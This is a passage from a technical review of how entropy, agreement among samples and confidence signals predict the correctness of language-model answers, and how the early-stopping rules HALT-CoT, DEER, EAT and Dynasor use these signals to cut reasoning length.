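Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study the same equality for whole texts, comparing the entropy of a model's generations with its mean surprisal on human writing. They credit the idea to Braverman and colleagues (2020), and show that it follows from ordinary calibration if one measures error by surprisal instead of counting answers as right or wrong. They also give a stricter version, which requires the equality to hold separately at each level of entropy. This version is more useful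 to a builder, because the equality can hold on average over all questions even when the model is overconfident on half of them and underconfident on the other half.

Even the stricter version of the check can miss poor calibration. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the correct one has a surprisal of 1 bit whichever it is, so the model would pass even if the answer listed first were always correct. Passing is therefore necessary for calibration but doesn't prove it.

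If no sample contains the true answer to a question, that answer's estimated probability is zero and its surprisal is infinite, which makes the average over all questions infinite too. The usual remedy is to reserve a little probability for answers that weren't sampled. If we reserve 1% on each of the 421 unanimous results from Arana and colleagues, the entropy is 0.08 bits and the mean surprisal is at least 0.64 bits. If we reserve 5%, the entropy is 0.29 bits and the mean surprisal is at least 0.48 bits. The models look overconfident either way, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how much we reserve, which is an arbitrary choice. It is therefore sensible to report the reserve along with the share of unanimous answers that are wrong.

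### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has zero entropy, just like a model that always gives the right one. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two hypothetical questions, one on a subject common in the model's training data and one on a subject rare in it. Five sampled answers agree on each question, so both questions have zero semantic entropy, but all five answers to the second are wrong. The paper concludes that semantic entropy captures only the randomness in how a model generates text (aleatoric uncertainty) and misses the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

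Ma and colleagues trace the problem to the way models compute probabilities. A model first gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. It then converts the logits to probabilities that add up to 1, which preserves only the differences between the logits. For example, logits of 12 and 8 for two tokens give the same probabilities as logits of 4 and 0. The researchers argue that the size of the logits, which this conversion discards, carries information about how well training covered the subject. Their alternative, semantic energy, still groups the answers by meaning but scores them by their average logits.

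They tested both measures on factual questions in Chinese (Chinese SimpleQA) and English (TriviaQA):

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, all questions (AUROC) | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Semantic energy, unanimous answers only (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.72 | 44% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.70 | 25% | 0.62 |
| ERNIE-21B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.77 | 23% | 0.59 |
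| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 14% | 0.66 |

The first column of results is evidence that entropy detects at least some lack of knowledge. These questions ask for facts, and a model that doesn't know a fact will often guess differently each time, which raises the entropy. If entropy were unrelated to knowledge, we would expect AUROCs much closer to 0.5.

But some of the errors probably have other causes. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* examines Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16–47% of the wrong answers from the instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow instructions, the model already gave substantial probability to the correct answer. A wrong answer therefore doesn't always mean that the model lacks the knowledge, so an AUROC for errors measures knowledge only indirectly.

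Entropy can't reveal that a model lacks knowledge when the model makes the same guess every time. Ma and colleagues write that nearly half of such unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets, but this is true of only one of their four combinations. In the other three, between 14% and 25% were wrong, which is still a lot for answers with the lowest possible entropy.

Semantic energy helps a little. Semantic entropy is zero for every unanimous answer, so its AUROC on those answers is exactly 0.5, while semantic energy reached 0.59 to 0.67. Over all questions, semantic energy improved the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. It requires access to logits, which many commercial models don't provide. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that training doesn't directly constrain the size of the logits, so semantic energy may not track uncertainty in another model.

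### How common confident errors are

Studies of confident errors report two rates that are easy to confuse. The first is the share of confident answers that are wrong, which is the error rate for an operator who trusts those answers. The second is the share of all wrong answers that entropy can't detect because they are confident.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports the largest measurement of the first rate. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the majority answer was more often correct when more samples agreed, but the rank correlations were modest, from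 0.20 to 0.59.

The full-sized GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA Diamond. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. These high-agreement errors made up about 70% of all its errors on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall (52%, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1), but its samples agreed less often, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. GPT-4.1 also had a higher expected calibration error than GPT-4.1 mini (0.41, compared with 0.30).

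Because the participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used, Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with the April 2025 versions and one fixed prompt. The two models were equally accurate, and GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent. Its errors also recurred across runs. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question.

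Two other results suggest where some of this false agreement comes from. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step cut the error rate of its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%, although the share of results with high agreement stayed at 59%. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) also reports that majority accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29 when Ding shuffled the answer options, so some of the agreement was evidently a preference for an option's position. On multiple-choice questions, a builder can detect this preference by shuffling the options between samples and counting votes by content instead of by letter.

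In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured the second rate for errors where the model has the knowledge to answer correctly but still gives a wrong answer with high certainty.

1. They selected trivia and search questions that a model answered correctly over repeated attempts, one of them greedy and five sampled.
2. They asked each question again after a distracting introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers.
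3. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the runner-up, and semantic entropy.
4. They set a threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each, and counted the errors on the certain side.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were classed as certain, depending on the model and the measure. With semantic entropy as the measure, the sets of certain errors under two different introductions overlapped by 7–27%, compared with 3–11% for randomly chosen errors, so these errors are not just noise. Instruction tuning seemed to make the model more confident in its errors. About a fifth of the errors from the base version of Mistral-7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of those from the instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9.

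Simhi and colleagues chose the introductions because they cause mistakes, and left out questions that the model couldn't answer in the first place, so these percentages are not the chance that a confident answer is wrong. Their count would miss a misconception that a model repeats under every prompt. The final version of the paper adds a detector that reads the model's internal activations and catches more of the confident errors they studied than earlier methods do.

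*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) gives a smaller, more recent count on TriviaQA. In four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by a Claude Sonnet model, three further samples all supported the wrong answer. One of these errors was about where the ambulance originated.

| Study | What counts as confident | Confident answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that are confident |
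|---|---|---|---|
| Arana and colleagues | All five samples agree | 9.5% | 40% |
| Ma and colleagues | All samples share one meaning | 14–44% | not reported |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond | At least 80% of 50 samples agree | 48% | about 70% |
| Simhi and colleagues | Above a fitted threshold | not reported | 10–40% |
| *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* | Three further samples all agree | not reported | 4 of 9 and 2 of 8 |

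The rates vary widely because the questions, models and definitions differ. None of them can be assumed to hold for a new system, but they suggest that confident errors are common enough that they need to be counted for each one.

### Why some tests favour entropy and others don't

In several careful tests, entropy predicted correctness well. Podolak and Verma asked a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 270 questions from five datasets, ranging from trivia to competition mathematics. They took ten samples per question without a reasoning trace, and only 37% of the majority answers were correct. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.56 for the model's stated confidence, also without reasoning. Letting the model reason for about 200 tokens before stating its confidence raised the AUROC of that confidence to 0.72. The mix of very easy and very hard questions probably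 helped entropy, because it makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tests an Apple model that runs on users' devices. It compares agreement among five samples with four signals that take less compute, including stated confidence and response length. Only agreement reliably separated right answers from wrong ones on both TriviaQA and GSM8K. Response length was useless on trivia (AUROC 0.51) and moderately useful on word problems (0.68). The style of the answers didn't help, because confident errors looked just like confident correct answers.

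Token entropy from a single output can also do well. Villani and colleagues tested their score on 80 combinations of model and dataset and found its performance statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that need several samples.

Other tests find only a very weak link between low entropy and correct answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measures semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and finds an AUROC of 0.58. Entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones, both close to zero. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 questions that depend on a definition the model hasn't been given. The entropy of ten votes had an AUROC of 0.62 overall and 0.56 when the missing definition gave a common word a new meaning, which made the obvious reading wrong.

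Separating two kinds of error helps reconcile these results. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* describes earlier work that drew fifteen samples per question and called an error self-consistent if every sample gave the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the inconsistent errors and 0.46 on the self-consistent ones. The second figure is below chance because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers have a little.

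AUROC compares one random correct answer with one random wrong answer, so if the correct answers stay the same, the overall figure is a weighted average of the two. If a share *s* of the errors is self-consistent:

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.46\,s + 0.88\,(1 - s)$$

If none of the errors are self-consistent, this gives 0.88. The figure falls to 0.78 if a quarter of them are, 0.67 if half are, and 0.57 if three quarters are. The two component figures will differ between models, but this range covers most of the results above. Entropy will therefore look much more useful on a test set where most errors are arbitrary guesses than on one where most are misconceptions.

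The share also depends on the model. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones, across 22,267 queries. The second figure is unusually low. Arana and colleagues got 0.64 to 0.80 from four commercial assistants, so instruction tuning doesn't always remove the signal. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* reports that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, which would weaken the signal in the models that early stopping is meant for. Ding's results with step-by-step prompts suggest the opposite for GPT-4.1 mini, so the effect probably has to be measured for each model.

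To get a realistic figure, a builder therefore needs test questions that contain misconceptions, ambiguous wording and missing context about as often as real users' questions do. The builder should also repeat the test when the model changes, since a new version can be more consistent without being more accurate.

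## When falling entropy during reasoning leads towards the truth

The tests so far compared answers to different questions to check whether low-entropy answers are right more often than high-entropy ones. A stopping rule instead relies on a fall in entropy within a single trace, on the assumption that the fall indicates progress. But a model can become more certain without becoming more likely to be right.

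Suppose a question has three candidate answers, and one reasoning step changes their probabilities like this:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.52 bits |
| After the step | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.75 bits |

The entropy halves, while the correct answer loses three quarters of its probability. A rule that stops reasoning when entropy falls below 0.8 bits would stop here and return a wrong answer.

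### The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues set out to state when the two kinds of progress go together. For each step *k* of a trace, they define one quantity for certainty and one for correctness. Written in bits, these are:

$$\delta_k = H_{k-1} - H_k \qquad\qquad \Delta_k^{*} = \log_2 \frac{P_k(\text{correct})}{P_{k-1}(\text{correct})}$$

Here *H*ₖ is the answer entropy after step *k*, and *P*ₖ(correct) is the probability of a correct answer then. The entropy reduction δ is positive when the model becomes more certain. The true-answer gain Δ* is positive when the correct answer becomes more likely, and it equals the drop in that answer's surprisal. In the table above, δ is 0.77 bits and Δ* is −2 bits.

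They then prove, with a two-answer example, that a fall in entropy does not imply a gain for the true answer. The model starts with a probability of 0.5 on each answer. Its next step is one of two equally likely tokens. One raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.9, and the other lowers it to 0.1. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits either way, but the log probability of the correct answer rises by 0.85 bits in one case and falls by 2.32 bits in the other, an average loss of 0.74 bits. The average probability of the correct answer stays at 0.5, because the probabilities before the step already average over the steps the model might take. The average change in bits is negative because the drop to 0.1 changes the logarithm more than the rise to 0.9 does.

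So something more is needed, and the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption supplies it as a condition. Among the steps that lower entropy, the average true-answer gain must be positive:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_k^{*} \mid \delta_k > 0\right] \ge \varepsilon_k > 0$$

The average is over questions and the model's own traces. Individual steps can still mislead, and the condition does not apply to steps that leave entropy unchanged or raise it.

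An invented example shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose a model gives probability 0.8 to its favourite of two answers, and the next step moves that to 0.9 or 0.7 with equal chance. Entropy falls only when it moves to 0.9. If the favourite is correct, this raises the correct answer's log-probability by 0.17 bits. If the favourite is wrong, the correct answer drops from 0.2 to 0.1, which lowers its log-probability by 1 bit. Over many such questions, the condition holds only if the favourite is correct on more than about 85% of them. Whether falling entropy leads towards the truth therefore depends largely on whether the model already favours the correct answer, which is less likely on hard questions.

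There is some evidence that reasoning strengthens a model's initial leaning. In *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), six models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model rated how strongly the text supported a given conclusion at each step. If a reasoner updates only on new evidence, its current belief should not predict the direction of its next change. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, stronger initial belief was associated with a larger move in the same direction. The effect per step was small, but on forecasting questions, set-ups with a larger effect also had worse Brier scores. This link with accuracy is a correlation, and the ratings measure the belief a text expresses, which may differ from the model's answer distribution.

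### Where training comes in

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that whether the assumption holds depends on training. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. If the steps of a written argument help predict its conclusion, the model can learn that dependence, and they prove that the dependence carries over when the model matches its training data closely enough. But this makes the trace informative about the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions connects the trace to the correct answer, because each solution ends with it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this connection by rewarding traces that end in correct answers. This argument explains why the assumption might hold, but they do not derive the assumption from any particular training objective.

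They looked for the effect in sixteen open models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K and SVAMP (school word problems), ARC (multiple-choice science) and the algebra part of MATH (competition problems).

1. Sample one trace per question, at temperature 0.7.
2. At evenly spaced points along the trace, sample 16 continuations through to a final answer.
3. Use the continuations to estimate the answer entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer at each point.
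4. Compute the correlation between the two along the trace, and average it over the questions.

A correlation near 1 means that the correct answer becomes more likely as entropy falls. A negative one means that it becomes less likely. Six of the models came in both a base and an instruction-tuned version:

| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH, base | MATH, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
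| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Across all four benchmarks, the instruction-tuned version had a higher correlation than the base version in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was LLaMA-3.2-3B on SVAMP, where the two were nearly equal. For the Gemma and LLaMA base models, falling entropy on GSM8K was associated with wrong answers, but the Qwen base models had strongly positive correlations there. A base model has not been instruction-tuned, but its pretraining text may still have included many worked solutions.

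These models differ in more than their training stage, so a fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence of cause. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues trained the base version of Gemma-2-2B on worked GSM8K solutions and measured the correlation on separate test questions every 25 training steps. The correlation began negative, rose steadily until it was positive, and stayed positive. This shows that supervised training on correct solutions can create a positive correlation, at least for questions like those in the training set.

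The correlation also depends on the content of the trace. When the researchers shuffled the tokens already written, keeping the length the same, the correlation for Qwen2.5-3B fell from 0.68 to −0.13, and those for three other models ended up close to zero. Doubling the number of continuations to 32 or changing the temperature had much less effect.

### Difficulty relative to ability

MATH is the hardest of the four benchmarks, and nearly every model had its lowest correlation there. In all three families in the table, the larger tuned model had a clearly higher correlation on MATH than the smaller one. These results fit the explanation from Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues that the link weakens when questions are too hard for the model.

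Their most striking result is for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (that is, trained on R1's outputs). Its correlation was about 0.80 on GSM8K and −0.77 on MATH. Taken at face value, the signal is a good guide on GSM8K but misleading on MATH.

The −0.77 may partly reflect a cap on output length, though. The researchers limited each generation to 600 tokens and treated any output without a readable answer as a "null" answer. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026), a related distilled model with a limit of about 32,000 tokens used 4,576 tokens on average on MATH-500 and got 88% of the problems right. Many of the 600-token traces were therefore probably cut off before the model reached an answer. If most continuations end in "null", the measured entropy and the estimated probability of the correct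 answer both fall, which produces a negative correlation even though the model has not settled on a wrong answer. The cap is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the related model averaged 1,840 tokens on GSM8K, also above the cap. Still, the comparison between small and large tuned models is firmer evidence about difficulty than this one figure.

None of these experiments tested the assumption itself. A direct test would estimate the average true-answer gain over entropy-reducing steps at every point in a trace, which Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues considered too computationally demanding. The correlation is a substitute that can give a different result. It is also positive for a trace in which entropy rises while the correct answer becomes less likely, and it doesn't measure the size of the gains and losses.

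### Token entropy in reasoning models

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, also concluded that the signal depends on training, though they measured something different. Their signal is token entropy, averaged over a first stretch of reasoning of up to 8,192 tokens. They compared this average between traces that ended right and traces that ended wrong. The comparison is clearest on GPQA Diamond, the only benchmark on which they tested all four models:

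| Model | Mean token entropy, correct | Mean token entropy, wrong | Cohen's *d* | Rough AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.40 bits | 0.56 bits | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.58 bits | 0.73 bits | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.86 bits | 1.03 bits | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24 bits | 0.26 bits | 0.19 | 0.55 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. The last column converts *d* to an AUROC, assuming both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The difference for Llama could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). When Llama refined its answers over four rounds, its entropy fell in much the same way for right and wrong answers.

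Sharma and Chopra attribute the contrast to the reinforcement learning used for the reasoning models, which they say Llama 3.3 lacks. That is plausible, but one model on one benchmark can't establish it, because Llama also differs from the others in its architecture, data and developer. The result also doesn't show that answer entropy would fail for Llama. In the sixteen-model experiment, answer entropy had clearly positive correlations for the smaller tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K, whose questions are easier.

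On the AIME mathematics competitions, *d* was as high as 1.95 for the reasoning models. Each test had only 30 problems, so each *d* was calculated using between 4 and 12 wrong answers. GPT-OSS 120B had a *d* of 1.72 on the 2024 problems and 0.66 on the 2025 problems, but the difference may be mostly noise.

Entropy levels are hard to compare across models. Llama's wrong answers had lower average entropy than the correct answers of every reasoning model in the table. Sharma and Chopra found no entropy threshold that worked for every model and benchmark.

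### How confidence develops in right and wrong traces

Hosseini and colleagues tracked confidence within individual traces. Each time the model wrote "Wait", they inserted a probe to get a provisional answer and measured confidence as the average probability of that answer's tokens. Correct traces usually reached high confidence well before the end. In wrong traces, confidence fluctuated, and they averaged over 25,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for correct ones. Some of that difference arises because a trace that reaches the token limit without settling on an answer is likely to count as wrong.

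Confidence also rose along the wrong traces. It distinguished correct traces from wrong ones well in the early steps but poorly in the late steps, where the two groups' average confidence converged. This may be partly because the quick, correct traces had already ended by then.

Hosseini and colleagues used these findings to build a rule that stops reasoning when confidence is high, or when low and unsteady confidence has persisted for too long. For the second condition, giving more weight to early steps worked better than weighting all steps equally, and giving more weight to late steps worked worst. But a trace with unsteady confidence can still have reached the right answer. In their example, the model had to find the largest four-digit number with a certain divisibility property. It found the correct answer, 5694, then kept rechecking it until it ran out of tokens.

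*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, the confidence of a trace's own tokens best separates right from wrong near the end. This need not contradict the finding by Hosseini and colleagues about early steps, because they measured uncertainty in a provisional answer rather than in the wording of the reasoning. They also counted steps from the start of the trace, whereas *Confidence Geometry* counted back from the end, which a live system can't do because it doesn't know where the end will be.

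*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studied models that take images as well as text. It found that as a trace converges on a conclusion, the probability of the matching answer rises whether or not the conclusion is right. In one case, the model grew steadily more confident in a measurement of 3 inches when the correct answer was 2. Reasoning often improved accuracy while making answer probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Agreement among ten separately sampled answers remained reliable.

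Question difficulty matters too. Hosseini and colleagues also tested DEER, an earlier rule that stops reasoning only when confidence passes a fixed threshold. With Qwen3-14B, DEER lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.5 on MATH-500, but by 4.7 on AIME and 9.2 on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3-4B also lost the most accuracy on GPQA Diamond, 2.8 points. The other two models did not, so harder questions don't always lead to larger losses.

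### What to check before trusting the signal

A user should check how the model was trained and how hard the questions are for it, but can't learn either from a label alone. Post-training can improve the direction of the signal even though it tends to damage calibration. Base models aren't always well calibrated either. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* finds that they are underconfident when they reason step by step on mathematics. On GSM8K, a base model's most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of its samples gave that answer. A threshold that suits one version of a model could make another stop reasoning too late or too soon.

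How well a stopping rule performs also depends on the model and the task, as *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds in a comparison of ten methods on five models and eight tasks.

It is possible to test the assumption roughly on a few hundred labelled questions:

1. Generate one trace per question, with the token limit the deployed system will use.
2. At about five points in each trace, sample 16 continuations. Use eight to estimate entropy and the other eight to estimate how often the answer is correct.
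3. Select the intervals in which entropy fell, and compute the average change in the share of correct answers.
4. Repeat the calculation separately for easy, middling and hard questions, judged by how often the model solves them in other full traces.

Splitting the continuations matters because chance variation in a shared sample would shift both estimates at once and look like the link being tested. Using the change in probability instead of the change in its logarithm avoids infinite values when no continuation is correct. Outputs that run out of tokens should be counted separately.

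With 200 questions, this takes 16,000 continuations, generated once for each model and kind of work. The breakdown by difficulty is the most useful part, because a test set of mostly easy questions can have a good average even when the share of correct answers on the hard ones drops as entropy falls. A new question's difficulty isn't known in live use, so the user also needs to group the results by something that is, such as subject or source. Low entropy isn't a reason to stop reasoning in any group where the share of correct answers doesn't rise as entropy falls.

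## Choosing a rule for stopping early

A stopping rule specifies what the software measures from an unfinished trace, how often, and which result ends the trace. Reported savings are hard to compare because some researchers measure them against a model's full reasoning, some against a fixed token limit, and some against a vote among forty samples.

### Entropy below a threshold: HALT-CoT

HALT-CoT applies answer entropy directly:

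1. Let the model write one reasoning step.
2. Score every answer on a list of candidates, rescale the scores to sum to 1, and compute the entropy.
3. If the entropy is below a threshold, stop and return the most likely candidate. Otherwise, continue.

The operator can also require low entropy at several consecutive steps before stopping the model. Laaouach tested this rule with five models on GSM8K, StrategyQA (yes/no questions) and CommonsenseQA (questions with five options). Accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of full reasoning, and the models wrote 15–30% fewer tokens. GPT-4 kept its 92% accuracy on GSM8K with a quarter fewer tokens.

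Laaouach suggests starting thresholds in bits for each kind of task. They are easier to judge as confidence, the probability of the leading answer. For a yes/no question with a threshold of 0.8 bits, we solve

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)=0.8$$

which gives *p* = 0.76. With more than two options, the confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. It is lowest when one rival has all of the remainder and highest when the other options share it equally.

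| Task | Threshold | Confidence if one rival has the rest | Confidence if the rest is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.8 bits | 76% | 76% |
| Five options | 0.7 bits | 81% | 89% |
| Numerical, 100 candidates | 0.7 bits | 81% | 94% |
| Numerical, 100 candidates | 0.5 bits | 89% | 96% |

So even if the model is perfectly calibrated, a yes/no answer that it returns exactly at the threshold is wrong 24% of the time. Entropy often falls well below the threshold in one step, which lowers the average error rate, but overconfidence raises it. Frequent checks can also raise it, because a rule that stops at the first low reading will sometimes stop on one that is low by chance.

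These error rates are consistent with the small change in accuracy that Laaouach reports, because entropy is probably far below the threshold when many questions end, and the model gets some of the others wrong even with full reasoning. But the test questions are old and fairly easy, and GPT-4's worked solutions on GSM8K are much shorter than the traces of current reasoning models. The rule also needs a list of possible answers that includes the correct one, and a threshold suited to each task. The results therefore give little idea of how well HALT-CoT would work on long traces or open-ended questions.

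### Confidence in a trial answer: DEER

DEER, the fixed-threshold rule that lost accuracy in Hosseini and colleagues' tests, doesn't need a list of candidates. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) built it around words such as "Wait", which often mark where a model finishes one line of thought and starts another.

1. When the model writes "Wait", replace the word with a request for the final answer.
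2. Let the model write a trial answer, and record the highest token probability at each position.
3. Compute the confidence from these probabilities.
4. If it exceeds 0.95, end the reasoning and let the model write its conclusion. Otherwise, delete the trial answer and resume the trace.

For a trial answer of *n* tokens, the confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities:

$$C=(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

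This prevents long answers from scoring low merely because they have more tokens, but it also means that *C* is not the probability of the whole answer. A three-token answer can pass the threshold when the probability of the full string is only 0.95³, or 86%. For a five-token answer, it can be as low as 77%. (The answer's total probability may be higher if the model could also write it in other ways.)

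Yang and colleagues tested eleven models on ten benchmarks and report traces 19.1–80.1% shorter on average, with accuracy gains of 0.3–5.0 points. The largest savings were on programming tasks. For three of the models, the averages over four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond were:

| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, DEER | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 69.2% | 38.5% |
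| Qwen3-14B | 82.8% | 83.7% | 42.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6% | 84.0% | 19.1% |

Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from answering before reaching the token limit. DEER improved accuracy more when the limit was tight, and in one of the paper's examples of full reasoning, the model found the correct answer at the first step, then kept checking it and never gave a final answer. On GPQA Diamond, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.7% with full reasoning, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its traces may have run out of tokens. An operator who sets a generous limit is likely to see a smaller gain, or none.

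The averages also hide a loss on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark where DEER cut the most tokens for Qwen3-14B. The model's accuracy there fell from 60.1% to 57.6%, and Hosseini and colleagues found a larger loss for the same model and benchmark.

Qwen3 models also tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) notes that DEER therefore has a second condition for these models. After the trial answer, the model must itself produce the marker that ends its reasoning. On MATH-500, using this marker alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence score alone. Someone who implements only the confidence formula may therefore get worse results than Yang and colleagues did.

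The choice of trigger word also affects how many traces end early. With a 14-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH-500, using "Wait" ended 87.6% of traces early, and 93.4% of those answers were correct. Using "Alternatively", which appears less often, ended only 54.8% of traces early. This lowered the overall saving from 33% to 27%, but overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 90.8% compared with 89.6%.

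### Steady entropy after the reasoning: EAT

A trial answer costs several tokens at each check. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, reduce this to about one. Their rule, short for Entropy After </Think>, works like this:

1. After each paragraph of reasoning, temporarily append the marker that ends the reasoning. The researchers also add the words "Final answer:".
2. Compute the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, over its whole vocabulary.
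3. Update a moving average and a moving variance of these entropies.
4. Stop when the variance falls below a threshold. Otherwise, remove the marker and continue.

If *E*ₙ is the latest entropy, the updates are:

$$M_n=(1-\alpha)M_{n-1}+\alpha E_n \qquad\qquad V_n=(1-\alpha)V_{n-1}+\alpha(E_n-M_n)^2$$

With the suggested α of about 0.2, the variance mostly reflects the last five paragraphs. The software also corrects the variance for starting at zero.

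EAT stops when entropy is steady, whether it is high or low. If a model remains evenly split between two answers, the entropy stays near 1 bit and the variance eventually falls below the threshold. Stopping then may be sensible, since more reasoning isn't resolving the choice, but it doesn't show that the model is confident.

EAT also measures the entropy of only the first token that follows the marker and any added words, so it can't distinguish 109 from 112 if the tokenizer splits numbers into digits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the signal may be less informative when a long output, such as a program, follows the reasoning.

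EAT reached similar accuracy with fewer tokens than cutting every trace at the same token limit. It used 12% fewer tokens on MATH-500 with an 8-billion-parameter model, 21–22% fewer on 15 AIME 2025 problems with two models, and only 6% fewer on MATH-500 with Llama-70B. These figures measure the benefit of adapting the length to each question, but not how much EAT saves compared with letting the model finish.

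On GPQA Diamond, EAT saved 9% of tokens in the multiple-choice version and 11% in an open-ended version, measured only on the questions that the model could eventually solve reliably (81 and 41, respectively). On questions it couldn't solve, the variance often stayed above the threshold and EAT used the whole token budget. An operator with many very hard questions would therefore save less, and would also need a token limit.

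EAT can also use a signal computed by a different model from the one doing the reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model successfully stopped Llama-70B, and a local 4-billion-parameter model stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saving at least a minute on each of three AIME questions. This requires access to the full text of the reasoning, and Wang and colleagues say Claude 3.7 was the only closed model that provided it.

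They also tried measuring the spread of answers directly, by sampling several answers after each paragraph and counting how many were different. This worked well only with 16 or more samples per check, and generating them used far more tokens than stopping early saved.

The entropy of the reasoning's own tokens requires no probe, but Wang and colleagues found it much noisier and less clearly related to accuracy. *Logit-Entropy Adaptive Stopping Heuristic for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) presents a rule that uses that kind of signal. The rule cut token use by 30–35% on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, another set of mathematics questions, but accuracy fell by 10 points.

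### Repeated agreement within one trace

Other rules look only at whether provisional answers match, so they don't need token probabilities. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, use one in Dynasor, a system for serving language models:

1. Every 64 tokens or so, insert a sentence in which the model seems to have suddenly found the answer, and let it complete the answer.
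2. Record the provisional answer, delete the probe and its response, and resume the trace.
3. Ignore any response that contains a word such as "wait" or "hmm".
4. Stop when a large enough share of the most recent answers match the latest one.

On three mathematics benchmarks, Dynasor used 11–29% fewer tokens at the same accuracy with distilled models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. For the 10% of problems where it saved the most, it used 34% fewer tokens on AIME and 53% fewer on MATH-500.

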